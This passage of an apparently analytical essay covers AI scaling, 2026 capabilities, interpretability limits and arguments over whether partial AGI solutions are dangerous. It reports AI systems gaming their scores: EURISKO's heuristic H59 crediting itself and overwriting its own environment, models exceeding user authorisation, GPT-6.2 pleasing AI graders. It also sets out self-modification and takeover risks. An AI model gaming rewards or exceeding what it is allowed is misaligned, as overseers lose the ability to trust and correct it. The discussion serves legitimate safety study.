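Developers can, however, predict fairly well how much a bigger training run will reduce the loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or computation. Some of the trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. The exact shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made little difference. For computation, *C*, used as efficiently as possible, the loss, *L*, followed roughly this rule:

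*L* is proportional to *C*^(−0.05)

If a company uses ten times as much computation, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of 11%. A hundred times as much cuts it by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. These returns were poor but dependable, and a company could estimate them before spending the money.

The rule came from fitting curves to results, not from a theory of intelligence, and part of the advice that came with it was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times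 each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Hoffmann and colleagues also added a minimum error to the formula, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word.

Developers of the largest models had thus been using their computation badly for about two years but still made rapid progress. This is good evidence that people can build capable systems with a faulty understanding of how to build them.

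Developers can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic, for example, so a model could learn to add while its loss barely changed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well.

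Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer counts. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit this rises to 59%, and at 99% to 95%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score seems to leap. The explanation is convincing for tasks like this one, but it helps only a developer who has already thought of testing five-digit sums, because the loss doesn't show what else the model has learned.

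Builders who lack a theory therefore learn what they have made, and what it still lacks, mostly by building it. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that people can see how hard some problems are only after partly solving them. Engineers had to teach self-driving cars to stay in their lane before they could learn that people would put traffic cones on the hoods to confuse them, or that a car would drive into wet concrete. The essay, written around the time of GPT-4, used this to explain why AGI might be further off than the rapid progress suggested. It said there was no apparent argument that adding neurons and training data would give models a long-term memory. But the same reasoning also supports building without a theory, because if nobody can list the missing parts in advance, researchers who wait for a complete list will never start.

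### What these systems can do at the end of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of this approach because its designers tried to exclude knowledge that a model could have learned from text. Its games are abstract, and the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026.

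By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It also cost less to run when it reasoned for longer, because it wasted fewer moves. In the standard set-up, ARC Prize paid about $48,000 for a score of 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and $26,000 for 62.7% at maximum effort.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), but only with an adapted set-up (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, so the 30-point gap probably has more to do with memory than with the ability to work out the rules. Even the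 lower score is at least seventy times the best systems' scores eight months earlier.

OpenAI is not alone in this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on an index of many tests, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. A cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matches September's GPT-6 Astra on this index at about 15% of the cost per task. Language models have also started to do well in robotics, where hand-built knowledge of the physical world might seem most necessary. Mowshowitz says robotics "is quickly falling to the bitter lesson". On one robotics test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41%, against a previous best of 20%.

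The most striking results are in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists results from a six-month period. In May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

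Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the first checks within hours. All 175,187 files compiled, and independently written proof checkers accepted the result. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

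A person still had a large part in the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting and then steered it to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with such a model than of what the model can do alone.

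Williams also says this sort of intelligence might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Whether any of these systems is AGI depends on the definition, but their builders have solved a large part of the capability problem without a theory of intelligence.

### What the builders can explain

Mathematicians know that the Riemann proof is correct but can't yet say why the hypothesis is true, and there is a similar gap in understanding of the models themselves. No readable version of the proof exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians had valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to contain new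 ideas, but Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it does.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that they are right to be concerned. When a model summarises a document, nobody can say in detail why it chose one word over another. Interpretability research tries to find out, and its results are a reasonable measure of how well developers can explain their systems.

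Neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because a single unit usually responds to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers can train a second network to separate the jumble into "features", many of which match a recognisable concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Adjusting features could also change the model's behaviour. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found a few per cent at most.

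In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps a model takes between a question and its answer. They found that a model adding 36 and 59 used two routes at once, one to estimate the total and the other to work out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were mostly short.

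The addition example is a reason to be cautious about the shorthand notes GPT-6 Astra writes when it plays ARC-AGI-3. The notes are readable and show which rules the model recorded, but not how it found them, and a model's own account of its method may be wrong. Marcus was disappointed, as a scientist, to know so little about how Astra works, and this left him less confident about what the model can do and what new risks it brings.

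AI systems may eventually do some of this research themselves. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra edited 0.016% of the parameters of a very small model, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. In its default setting, with long-form reasoning switched off, the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52%. When Astra tried the same thing on another small model that rarely repeats itself, the gain was less than one percentage point. So Astra found a useful way to suppress one fault in a tiny network, but this is little evidence that Astra could explain how the network does mathematics.

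People can build systems that are completely readable, but at present such systems are weak. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series. Every step of its reasoning is readable, and it costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, while the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private ones, according to Faisal. The two sets of puzzles differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic programs, and they raised their score to 31.53% by combining their program with a neural network.

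### What remains of the 2008 claim

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that AGI researchers were ordinary, and gave this as a reason not to panic when yet another project promised general intelligence within five years. This reassurance no longer works, because people who cannot explain intelligence have built systems that do a great deal of intellectual work. A company's lack of a theory of intelligence is now only weak evidence that it will fail.

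Amodei himself says that AI's builders don't understand how their systems work. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that researchers fail to notice what they are missing, and Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, has published an essay about it. He may still have misjudged how long the work will take. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, but two years earlier it gave only partial insight into a quarter of short prompts. He also wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before anyone could properly examine how it works. He called for more research and for export controls that might give researchers more time, while Anthropic kept building. Critics can fairly call this reckless, though it is hard to argue that Amodei was unaware of the problem.

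Some evidence suggests that developers could also solve the alignment problem by training and testing, without a theory. OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard or impossible tasks would go beyond what their users had authorised. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that an earlier model did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. This looks like the progress a trainer makes in improving a dog's behaviour without knowing any neurology. But Mowshowitz finds that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

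Success in mathematics can be defined exactly. Experts had written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and vetted the wording before Alpöge's proof appeared, so a program could confirm that he had proved that statement and not a slightly different one. Nobody has specified what users intend nearly as precisely. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and if the score is slightly wrong, a more capable model may get better at exploiting the mistake. A developer who can't look inside such a model can judge it only by its behaviour, and a model that has learned to do well on tests can behave just like one that does what people want.

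## The case that partial solutions are dangerous

People who think partial solutions to AGI are dangerous expect researchers to learn how to make a system capable before they learn how to control its goals, because capability is easier to measure than goals. Most half-finished inventions do no harm, but an aircraft with an engine and no way to steer is more dangerous than one with neither. Developing capability first could end badly in at least five ways. These rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and still accept another.

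### Pooled results

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky claimed that researchers could be harmless as individuals but dangerous as a community. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a general system needs ten ideas and that each of twenty research groups finds one of them at random. If the groups keep their results secret, nobody can build the system, because each group has only one idea. If they publish, the chance that all twenty groups missed any particular idea is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the community has almost nine of the ten ideas on average, even though no group has done anything remarkable.

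Each group has solved a piece of the capability problem, and nobody has worked on alignment. How much harm follows when someone assembles the pieces depends partly on how suddenly the last one makes a difference. A reader asked Yudkowsky under the essay whether he expected AGI to creep up through successive improvements or to take over explosively once someone added one essential algorithm. If it creeps up, people have a chance to notice trouble while they can still stop.

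Alignment research can also be combined with other people's work. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one reader suggested that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of Friendly AI just as someone else finished a powerful AGI, they might be able to combine the two. Another disagreed that the work could be divided this way, because a single overflow error, in which a number becomes too large for the computer to store correctly, might raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10^50. This reader concluded that a robust solution would have to cover the working code and even the hardware, so whoever had one would already have built the AGI.

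The argument therefore depends on capability results being easier to combine than alignment results, and this is its weakest premise. There is some reason to believe it. A programmer can copy a trick from another group and see within days whether the program does better, without knowing why the trick works. *2018 Update*, a strategy document Nate Soares wrote with colleagues as MIRI's executive director (Soares 2018), describes knowledge that is much harder to pass on. Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism were mostly right, but he could share them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes until James Clerk Maxwell put them into mathematics. Soares thought nobody in 2018 could even state the alignment problem precisely.

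Yet some alignment methods have spread quickly. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers is now standard, because companies could see that it made their products better. Methods that matter only for systems nobody has built yet are the least likely to spread this way.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A program that improves itself by trial and error might become capable without anyone, including its author, understanding the result. The best-known early example is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford. His previous program, AM, had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. It eventually ran out of interesting things to do because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, which Lenat wanted EURISKO to do.

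Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stores everything it works with as a record divided into slots. The record for a weapon in a war game has slots for how well the weapon hits at short range, who created the record, and how much the weapon is worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The program also keeps lists of tasks. It takes the highest-priority task, runs the heuristics that might help, and reviews what happened, which can change the worth of the concepts involved. Heuristics are also stored as records, so the program can use heuristics to change heuristics.

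In one run, for example, the program had often used a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic was to generalise anything that had often been successful. H12 applied only when several conditions were all true, so a third heuristic produced a version that applied when any one of them was. The new version applied much more often but was useful no more often. The program deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. After testing them, it kept that one and a variant of another.

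According to the journalist George Johnson, this changed the records. At first every slot for a concept's creator contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more contained the name of a heuristic.

Lenat made EURISKO famous by entering its designs in a national tournament for *Traveller*, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO started from a similar fleet, ran simulated battles between variants, and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, the fleet lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, and after four more exchanges the enemy had none left. Lenat won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

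Many of EURISKO's winning ideas exploited loopholes in the tournament rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This suited Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been less useful to a navy that wanted a good warship.

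The program also found loopholes in its own scoring. One of its first new heuristics, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he realized that whenever the program recorded a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had nothing to do with the find. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could rewrite any ordinary safeguard. Lenat finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

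When EURISKO worked on Lisp, the language it was written in, it also came up with operations that overwrote data its own working environment depended on. Lenat found this hard to prevent too, once the program could do it.

EURISKO solved part of the capability problem, because it could improve its own methods in fields where it could simulate the results. But it had no theory of which changes would preserve what Lenat wanted. In a much more capable program, a fault like H59's could survive into every later version, and the program might remove the safeguards before its author checked it. Even a small risk of error adds up over many changes. If a program rewrites itself a thousand times and has a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals intact each time, it has about a 37% chance of keeping them throughout.

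### The dispute over rebuilding EURISKO

In 2009 a programmer in Russia posted *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had just founded. The programmer complained that nobody had ever reproduced Lenat's results and proposed that volunteers write an open-source version. Yudkowsky replied that this road "does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI", and that he was glad Lenat had not published the code. He had felt differently in December 1999, when he wrote in a mailing-list thread about getting hold of the code that he had emailed Lenat and received no answer.

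As in 2008, Yudkowsky thought that safe self-improvement requires a precise theory. EURISKO took the opposite approach, throwing together whatever works. He said it was a first step along a path that ended in disaster, but not that EURISKO itself was capable enough to be dangerous. When the programmer asked whether he really thought the distance from "ooh, cool" to "oh, shit" was so short, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how long it was. He thought that anything even slightly better than earlier attempts had a noticeable chance of going wrong.

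Several readers found this absurd. One cited a 2005 paper by leading researchers in which a program learned to control a simulated monkey in a playroom on a five-by-five grid. He or she doubted that the monkey would break out and take over the world. Another reader answered that great apes and humans have very similar brains but enormously different abilities, so someone who combined existing methods in the right way might produce a similar jump. Another objection was that computers themselves were a first step on the same path.

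The readers also disagreed about whether people could learn anything useful from such experiments. One knew of no major program whose author had finished writing it before first trying to run it, and another thought EURISKO could at least provide an example of intelligence other than animal brains. A reader who had once agreed with them said that studying the theory more closely had changed his mind, and that tinkering gave only clumsy intuitions. He was probably too pessimistic about tinkering. Another reader pointed out that people had developed aircraft by trial and error, in reply to someone who had mocked tinkering by comparing it to designing aircraft that way.

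Some readers suspected that EURISKO had never worked as advertised, and that Lenat had supplied the intelligence. Lenat had been fairly open about his part. After about every 12 hours of running time, he looked through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the first tournament win and the program with 40%. But nobody could check without the code. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had made a similar complaint about AM, which he called a "methodological failure" because no one had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

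Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer searched for some filenames in Lenat's thesis and found the code among his old files in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory (White_Flame, 2023, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). A password had protected the files while he was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, got EURISKO running with almost no changes and published the code with instructions, so anyone can now run the program that Yudkowsky was glad to see kept private.

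Nothing terrible followed the discovery of EURISKO's code. White_Flame doubted that anyone would do much more with the code than get it to run, since it is dense and often has no comments. The lack of harm is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who was worried about what people might build after EURISKO, and by 2023 AI researchers had better places to start. The discovery shows that the program existed and ran, but not how much of the tournament victory was Lenat's.

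The argument's weakest premise is that a program like this would keep improving. Lenat hoped EURISKO would improve the code that controlled it, but every attempt produced bugs. He concluded that a large program is in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", in which a random change almost always breaks something. After about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, EURISKO had found no powerful new heuristics for either.

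However, this obstacle may not protect anyone from modern AI. A neural network usually still works after each tiny change that training makes to its parameters, so AI systems that train their successors would not need to edit a fragile program, as EURISKO did. Developers still could not tell which changes preserve the goals they care about.

### Learning ability without human motives

People who can do great harm often don't want to, because they evolved to feel affection and shame and to want other people's approval. One plan for safe AGI is to keep these motives by copying a person. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. Researchers call this whole brain emulation, or uploading.

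Philosopher Nick Bostrom described a problem with this plan in *Superintelligence* (2014). Long before neuroscientists can copy a whole brain, they may understand enough about how it learns for engineers to borrow some of its methods. Research meant to emulate a person would first produce a brain-inspired AI that lacks the person's motives.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this case more specific in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He distinguishes a learning system, which includes the cortex and builds knowledge during a person's life, from a steering system in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which supplies innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts. AI companies have an obvious use for the learning system. They have much less reason to work out the complicated innate circuits behind compassion, since they can supply their own reward.

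Suppose a company copies the brain's learning system and rewards it for the balance of a bank account. The AI would learn a great deal about people, including what frightens them and whom they trust, because this would help it make money. Nothing in the reward would make it reluctant to frighten them. The company would have solved the capability problem, and perhaps much of the explanation problem for learning, but left out the part of the brain that makes most people treat others decently.

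An emulated person could be dangerous too. In the 2009 discussion, one reader said that running on a computer would not give an uploaded person any special powers, and another replied that being able to copy and paste oneself was "a pretty good superpower". Human motives also include revenge and ambition. Bostrom's and Byrnes's concern is a reason to think that stopping halfway could be worse than full emulation, but not that full emulation would be safe.

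The argument's weakest premise is that AGI will come from studying the brain. Today's most capable systems learned mainly by predicting human writing, which gave them a detailed knowledge of human motives that a copied cortex would have to acquire from scratch. This training did not necessarily make them share those motives, but their developers now train them to behave as if they did, which is more than the argument assumes a company would try.

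### Values that are nearly right

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues in Reducing Suffering's *Near miss* that an AI with almost the right values could be worse than one with completely wrong ones. An AI indifferent to people, such as the usual example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, would kill everyone but have no particular reason to create anything that can suffer. An AI that cares about minds but gets something wrong about them might fill the universe with suffering minds.

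Tomasik's simplest case is an AI that has a perfect description of what people value and is told to produce as much of it as possible. If someone makes a sign error, the AI instead produces as little of it as possible, and a more accurate description makes the result worse.

Suppose the worst possible future contains a million units of suffering and the future we would otherwise get contains one. An AI that successfully minimised suffering could prevent at most that one unit. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a flipped sign makes it maximise suffering instead, the expected suffering is 10 units, which is ten times worse than leaving suffering out of its goals. The two options break even when the chance of error is one in a million. The same error matters much less to someone who wants more happiness, because there is little happiness now compared with what is possible, so there is little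 to lose.

The numbers are only illustrative, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. It also assumes that the error exactly reverses the goal, whereas most mistakes in a complicated description would produce something else.

In his more realistic case, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as it can, and it slightly misunderstands happiness. The beings it makes are a bit abnormal, and many have severe depression or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer far less than with a flipped sign, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering, but there could be a vast number of minds.

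*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes something close to a sign error in a real AI system. They were training a small language model on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the term that normally kept the model's text close to ordinary English, so the text stayed fluent. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

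That model was harmless, and the researchers could fix the bug and start again. But the incident supports Tomasik's point that a system that mostly works can do worse things than one that is more thoroughly broken. The model wrote the worst thing its raters had described because most of it was working, whereas a more ordinary fault would have made it write nonsense.

Tomasik also gives an example that doesn't involve AI, in which a wrong reply did damage that gibberish would not have done. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email warning that someone had tried to get into Podesta's account. The email was itself an attack. A staff member answered that it was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

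If Tomasik is right, some alignment research could make things worse. The risk of narrowly missing human values would be close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody would point an AI towards them, and zero with perfect research. It is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on now. Tomasik suggests more work on avoiding near misses, and does not conclude that alignment research should stop. One example is keeping an AI's design far away from any design that would produce something worse than extinction, which a developer might do by not giving the AI a complete description of human values.

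Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering on that scale is comparable to human extinction in severity and probability. They also think that people with many different values have an interest in preventing it. Other writers worry about a more familiar kind of partial solution, in which a powerful group aligns an AI with itself and uses it to rule everyone else permanently.

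This argument assumes that researchers have solved the capability problem and most of the alignment problem, leaving only a small error. Its weakest premise is that such an error is likely to have terrible outcomes. Developers can guard against a flipped sign by having independent teams write the goal and compare their versions. An AI that roughly understands human values may also know that people hate torture more than almost anything, and avoid it. A paperclip machine, by contrast, might simulate people in agony if that helped its calculations. Tomasik raises this last possibility and says it is not obvious that near misses are worse overall. He thinks they may still deserve special attention, because a case like the flipped sign would be so bad that even a low probability matters.

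### Skill at research without judgement about safety

A developer could also build an AI that is very good at AI research but poor at judging whether the results are safe. Such a system might fall well short of AGI and still help its developers close the remaining gaps, as Demski suggested. They might then have a much more capable system before anyone knew how to align it. AI companies already use their models for a growing share of their research.

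Lenat's experience suggests why AI might become good at capability research without becoming good at alignment research. He concluded that automated discovery works only where a program can carry out experiments or simulate them. A program could not test its ideas about life on other planets, for example, even though the subject is almost unexplored. Much capability research suits automation well by this standard, because a computer can train a model, test it and read the score, but research on aligning systems more capable than their makers gets no such feedback.

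In the 2009 discussion, a sceptic argued that an AI could not check improvements to itself, because the main thing to test in version 2 is whether it can build a good version 3, which means testing whether version 3 can build version 4, and so on without end. Someone replied that version 1 could give version 2 other hard programming problems whose answers version 1 could verify, and that skill at those problems would be a good guide to skill at building the next version.

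The reply works well for capability but not for an AI's goals. Another reader in the same discussion argued that no amount of good behaviour would be enough, because the AI might be insincere, or sincere but badly mistaken.

Faster research would make the problem worse. Suppose that 1% of the changes that raise a model's test scores also make its goals less reliable, in a way that no test detects. A human team that adopts 20 changes a month would adopt a harmful one about every five months. If AIs did the research and the company adopted 1,000 changes a month, about ten of them would be harmful.

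Each morning, Lenat could read what EURISKO had produced and delete what he didn't like. A company can't do that if its systems produce more research than its staff have time to read. It can still adopt fewer changes, so the harm depends on competition or carelessness as well as on the technology.

The weakest premise is that judgement about safety will continue to lag. Computers can check some safety research too, such as whether a monitoring program catches a fault that researchers have planted. An AI that is good at experiments might make fast progress on this kind of research, and developers could choose to assign it first. But they would need to know which of the AI's conclusions to trust, and if they lack good judgement about safety, they may not notice that their AI lacks it too.

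### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

If a harmless result can become dangerous when someone else combines it with their own, the obvious precaution is not to publish it. MIRI adopted this policy in November 2018. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the rule that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. If MIRI did release a result, it would usually be for some specific safety benefit.

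Like Yudkowsky, Soares feared that researchers would reach AGI the way evolution reached human intelligence. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting things that were only correlated with doing so, such as sweet food, and then invented ice cream and birth control. Soares thought an AI produced by a huge amount of training might likewise pursue goals quite different from those its developers had trained it for.

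MIRI wanted to resolve basic confusions about intelligence before that happened. Some of its new projects looked for an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, one that would be as widely applicable but much easier to understand and align. MIRI had reason to hesitate to publish this work, because a new general method might help other people build AGI, whatever its inventors wanted it for. Soares admitted, though, that the work would not produce a system that could sort pictures of cats any time soon.

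MIRI had shown this caution before. Anna Salamon, one of its board members, recalled in the same document that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and it had no practical use in engineering.

A serious objection to the policy is that it conflicted with MIRI's own plan. Soares hoped to pass on a clearer understanding to the people who would build AGI, but they couldn't learn from research they hadn't read. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. For example, people argued for decades about whether EURISKO had worked, while the code that might have helped them was password-protected.

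A reader raised another difficulty in 2009, dismissing Yudkowsky's wish to keep EURISKO's code private as "security by obscurity". On this view, secrecy mainly holds back careful people. A reckless group can discover the same thing independently, and the careful people will then be less prepared. The objection is strongest when many groups are close to the same discovery, and weaker for an idea that few others would think of, which is what MIRI hoped to have.

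A group also can't easily defend its secrecy without giving something away. When Yudkowsky explained why rebuilding EURISKO was a bad idea, one reader answered, "You just made me want to participate even more!" Yudkowsky said this was why he normally avoided pointing out dangerous paths until someone proposed to follow one. He may have been right, but a group that can't say what it is hiding is asking people to trust its judgement.

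MIRI's step had some support from outside. OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, had written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

MIRI restated the policy in its *2018 in review* (2019), which reported three new research staff and expected six to eight hires in total by the end of 2019. In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the research directions it had kept private had largely failed and that it would no longer focus on them. By the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it had turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader who welcomed the change concluded that "if we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work".

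Clark got little data, because MIRI's private research failed for reasons that may have had nothing to do with secrecy, and outsiders can't tell whether publishing any of it would have been dangerous. Meanwhile, companies built far more capable systems with the training methods MIRI had hoped to replace.

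## The case that partial solutions are safe or necessary

In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg told Yudkowsky that a plan like the one MIRI later followed would probably fail. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years after that, understood Yudkowsky to want an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on this order was unlikely to build one first.

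Legg thinks people need working systems to learn how to make AGI safe. Other defenders of partial solutions think that developers can permanently leave out the dangerous part, or that waiting for a complete solution would do more harm than it prevents.

### Learning safety from working systems

Yudkowsky replied that Legg was treating one problem as two. He wrote that "FAI [Friendly AI] problems are AGI problems", except that the builder has to rule out a large share of possible designs as unstable. He argued that nobody could build a mind first and add Friendliness later, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI".

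Legg was willing to accept this, but it made Yudkowsky's plan look worse to him. If Friendly AI is AGI with extra restrictions, Yudkowsky's small group was trying to solve a harder problem than its many competitors, with fewer methods. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since that was probably the one that would matter. He would rather face a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would. In 2009 he compared the Singularity Institute's plan to betting on a single, highly constrained horse, and suggested funding several promising teams instead.

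This makes sense only if some safety work provides some safety. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought it mostly doesn't, because very few designs are safe and one that is slightly wrong is not safe at all. But he agreed that people facing near-certain doom should use a plan with a 1% chance of success, so he and Legg disagreed mainly about the odds. Ordinary safety work is worth doing if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 20%, but if it raises the chance only to 1.1%, people would do better to persuade the leading project to wait, as Nesov suggested.

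Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, turned the case for learning from working systems into a research programme. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very likely end the human race. Goertzel knew the institute well, having been its director of research, at least in title, while it helped fund his AGI project.

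He could find no clear written argument for the idea, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it may well improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
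- Unless it started from a provably Friendly design, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first point reasonably plausible and doubted the others. Human values have changed a great deal over history, and he thought they were fairly robust. He expected AGI to reach the level of a highly intelligent person gradually and obviously, before any sudden self-improvement. He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof, because it would rely on a theory of physics that might change and on a precise definition of "safe" that nobody had. And he suspected that any general intelligence running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

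His alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

Goertzel also thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader defended a similar hope by arguing from economics that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. Nesov answered that this compares trading with people to ignoring them, and that an AGI could also take people apart and make something more useful from the material. Another reader thought the trouble had already started, with companies that pursue money without creating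 value and political parties that care more about campaign funds than about problems. The reader asked how people could curb something more intelligent than themselves if they can't stop these.

Events have mostly supported Legg and Goertzel's views on how people learn. Interpretability researchers needed trained networks to examine, and developers learned the effects of training on human ratings by trying it. When MIRI published its research agenda, one defender agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable for thinking about safety, but replied that nobody had one yet and that it would be imprudent to wait. Researchers now have prototypes to study.

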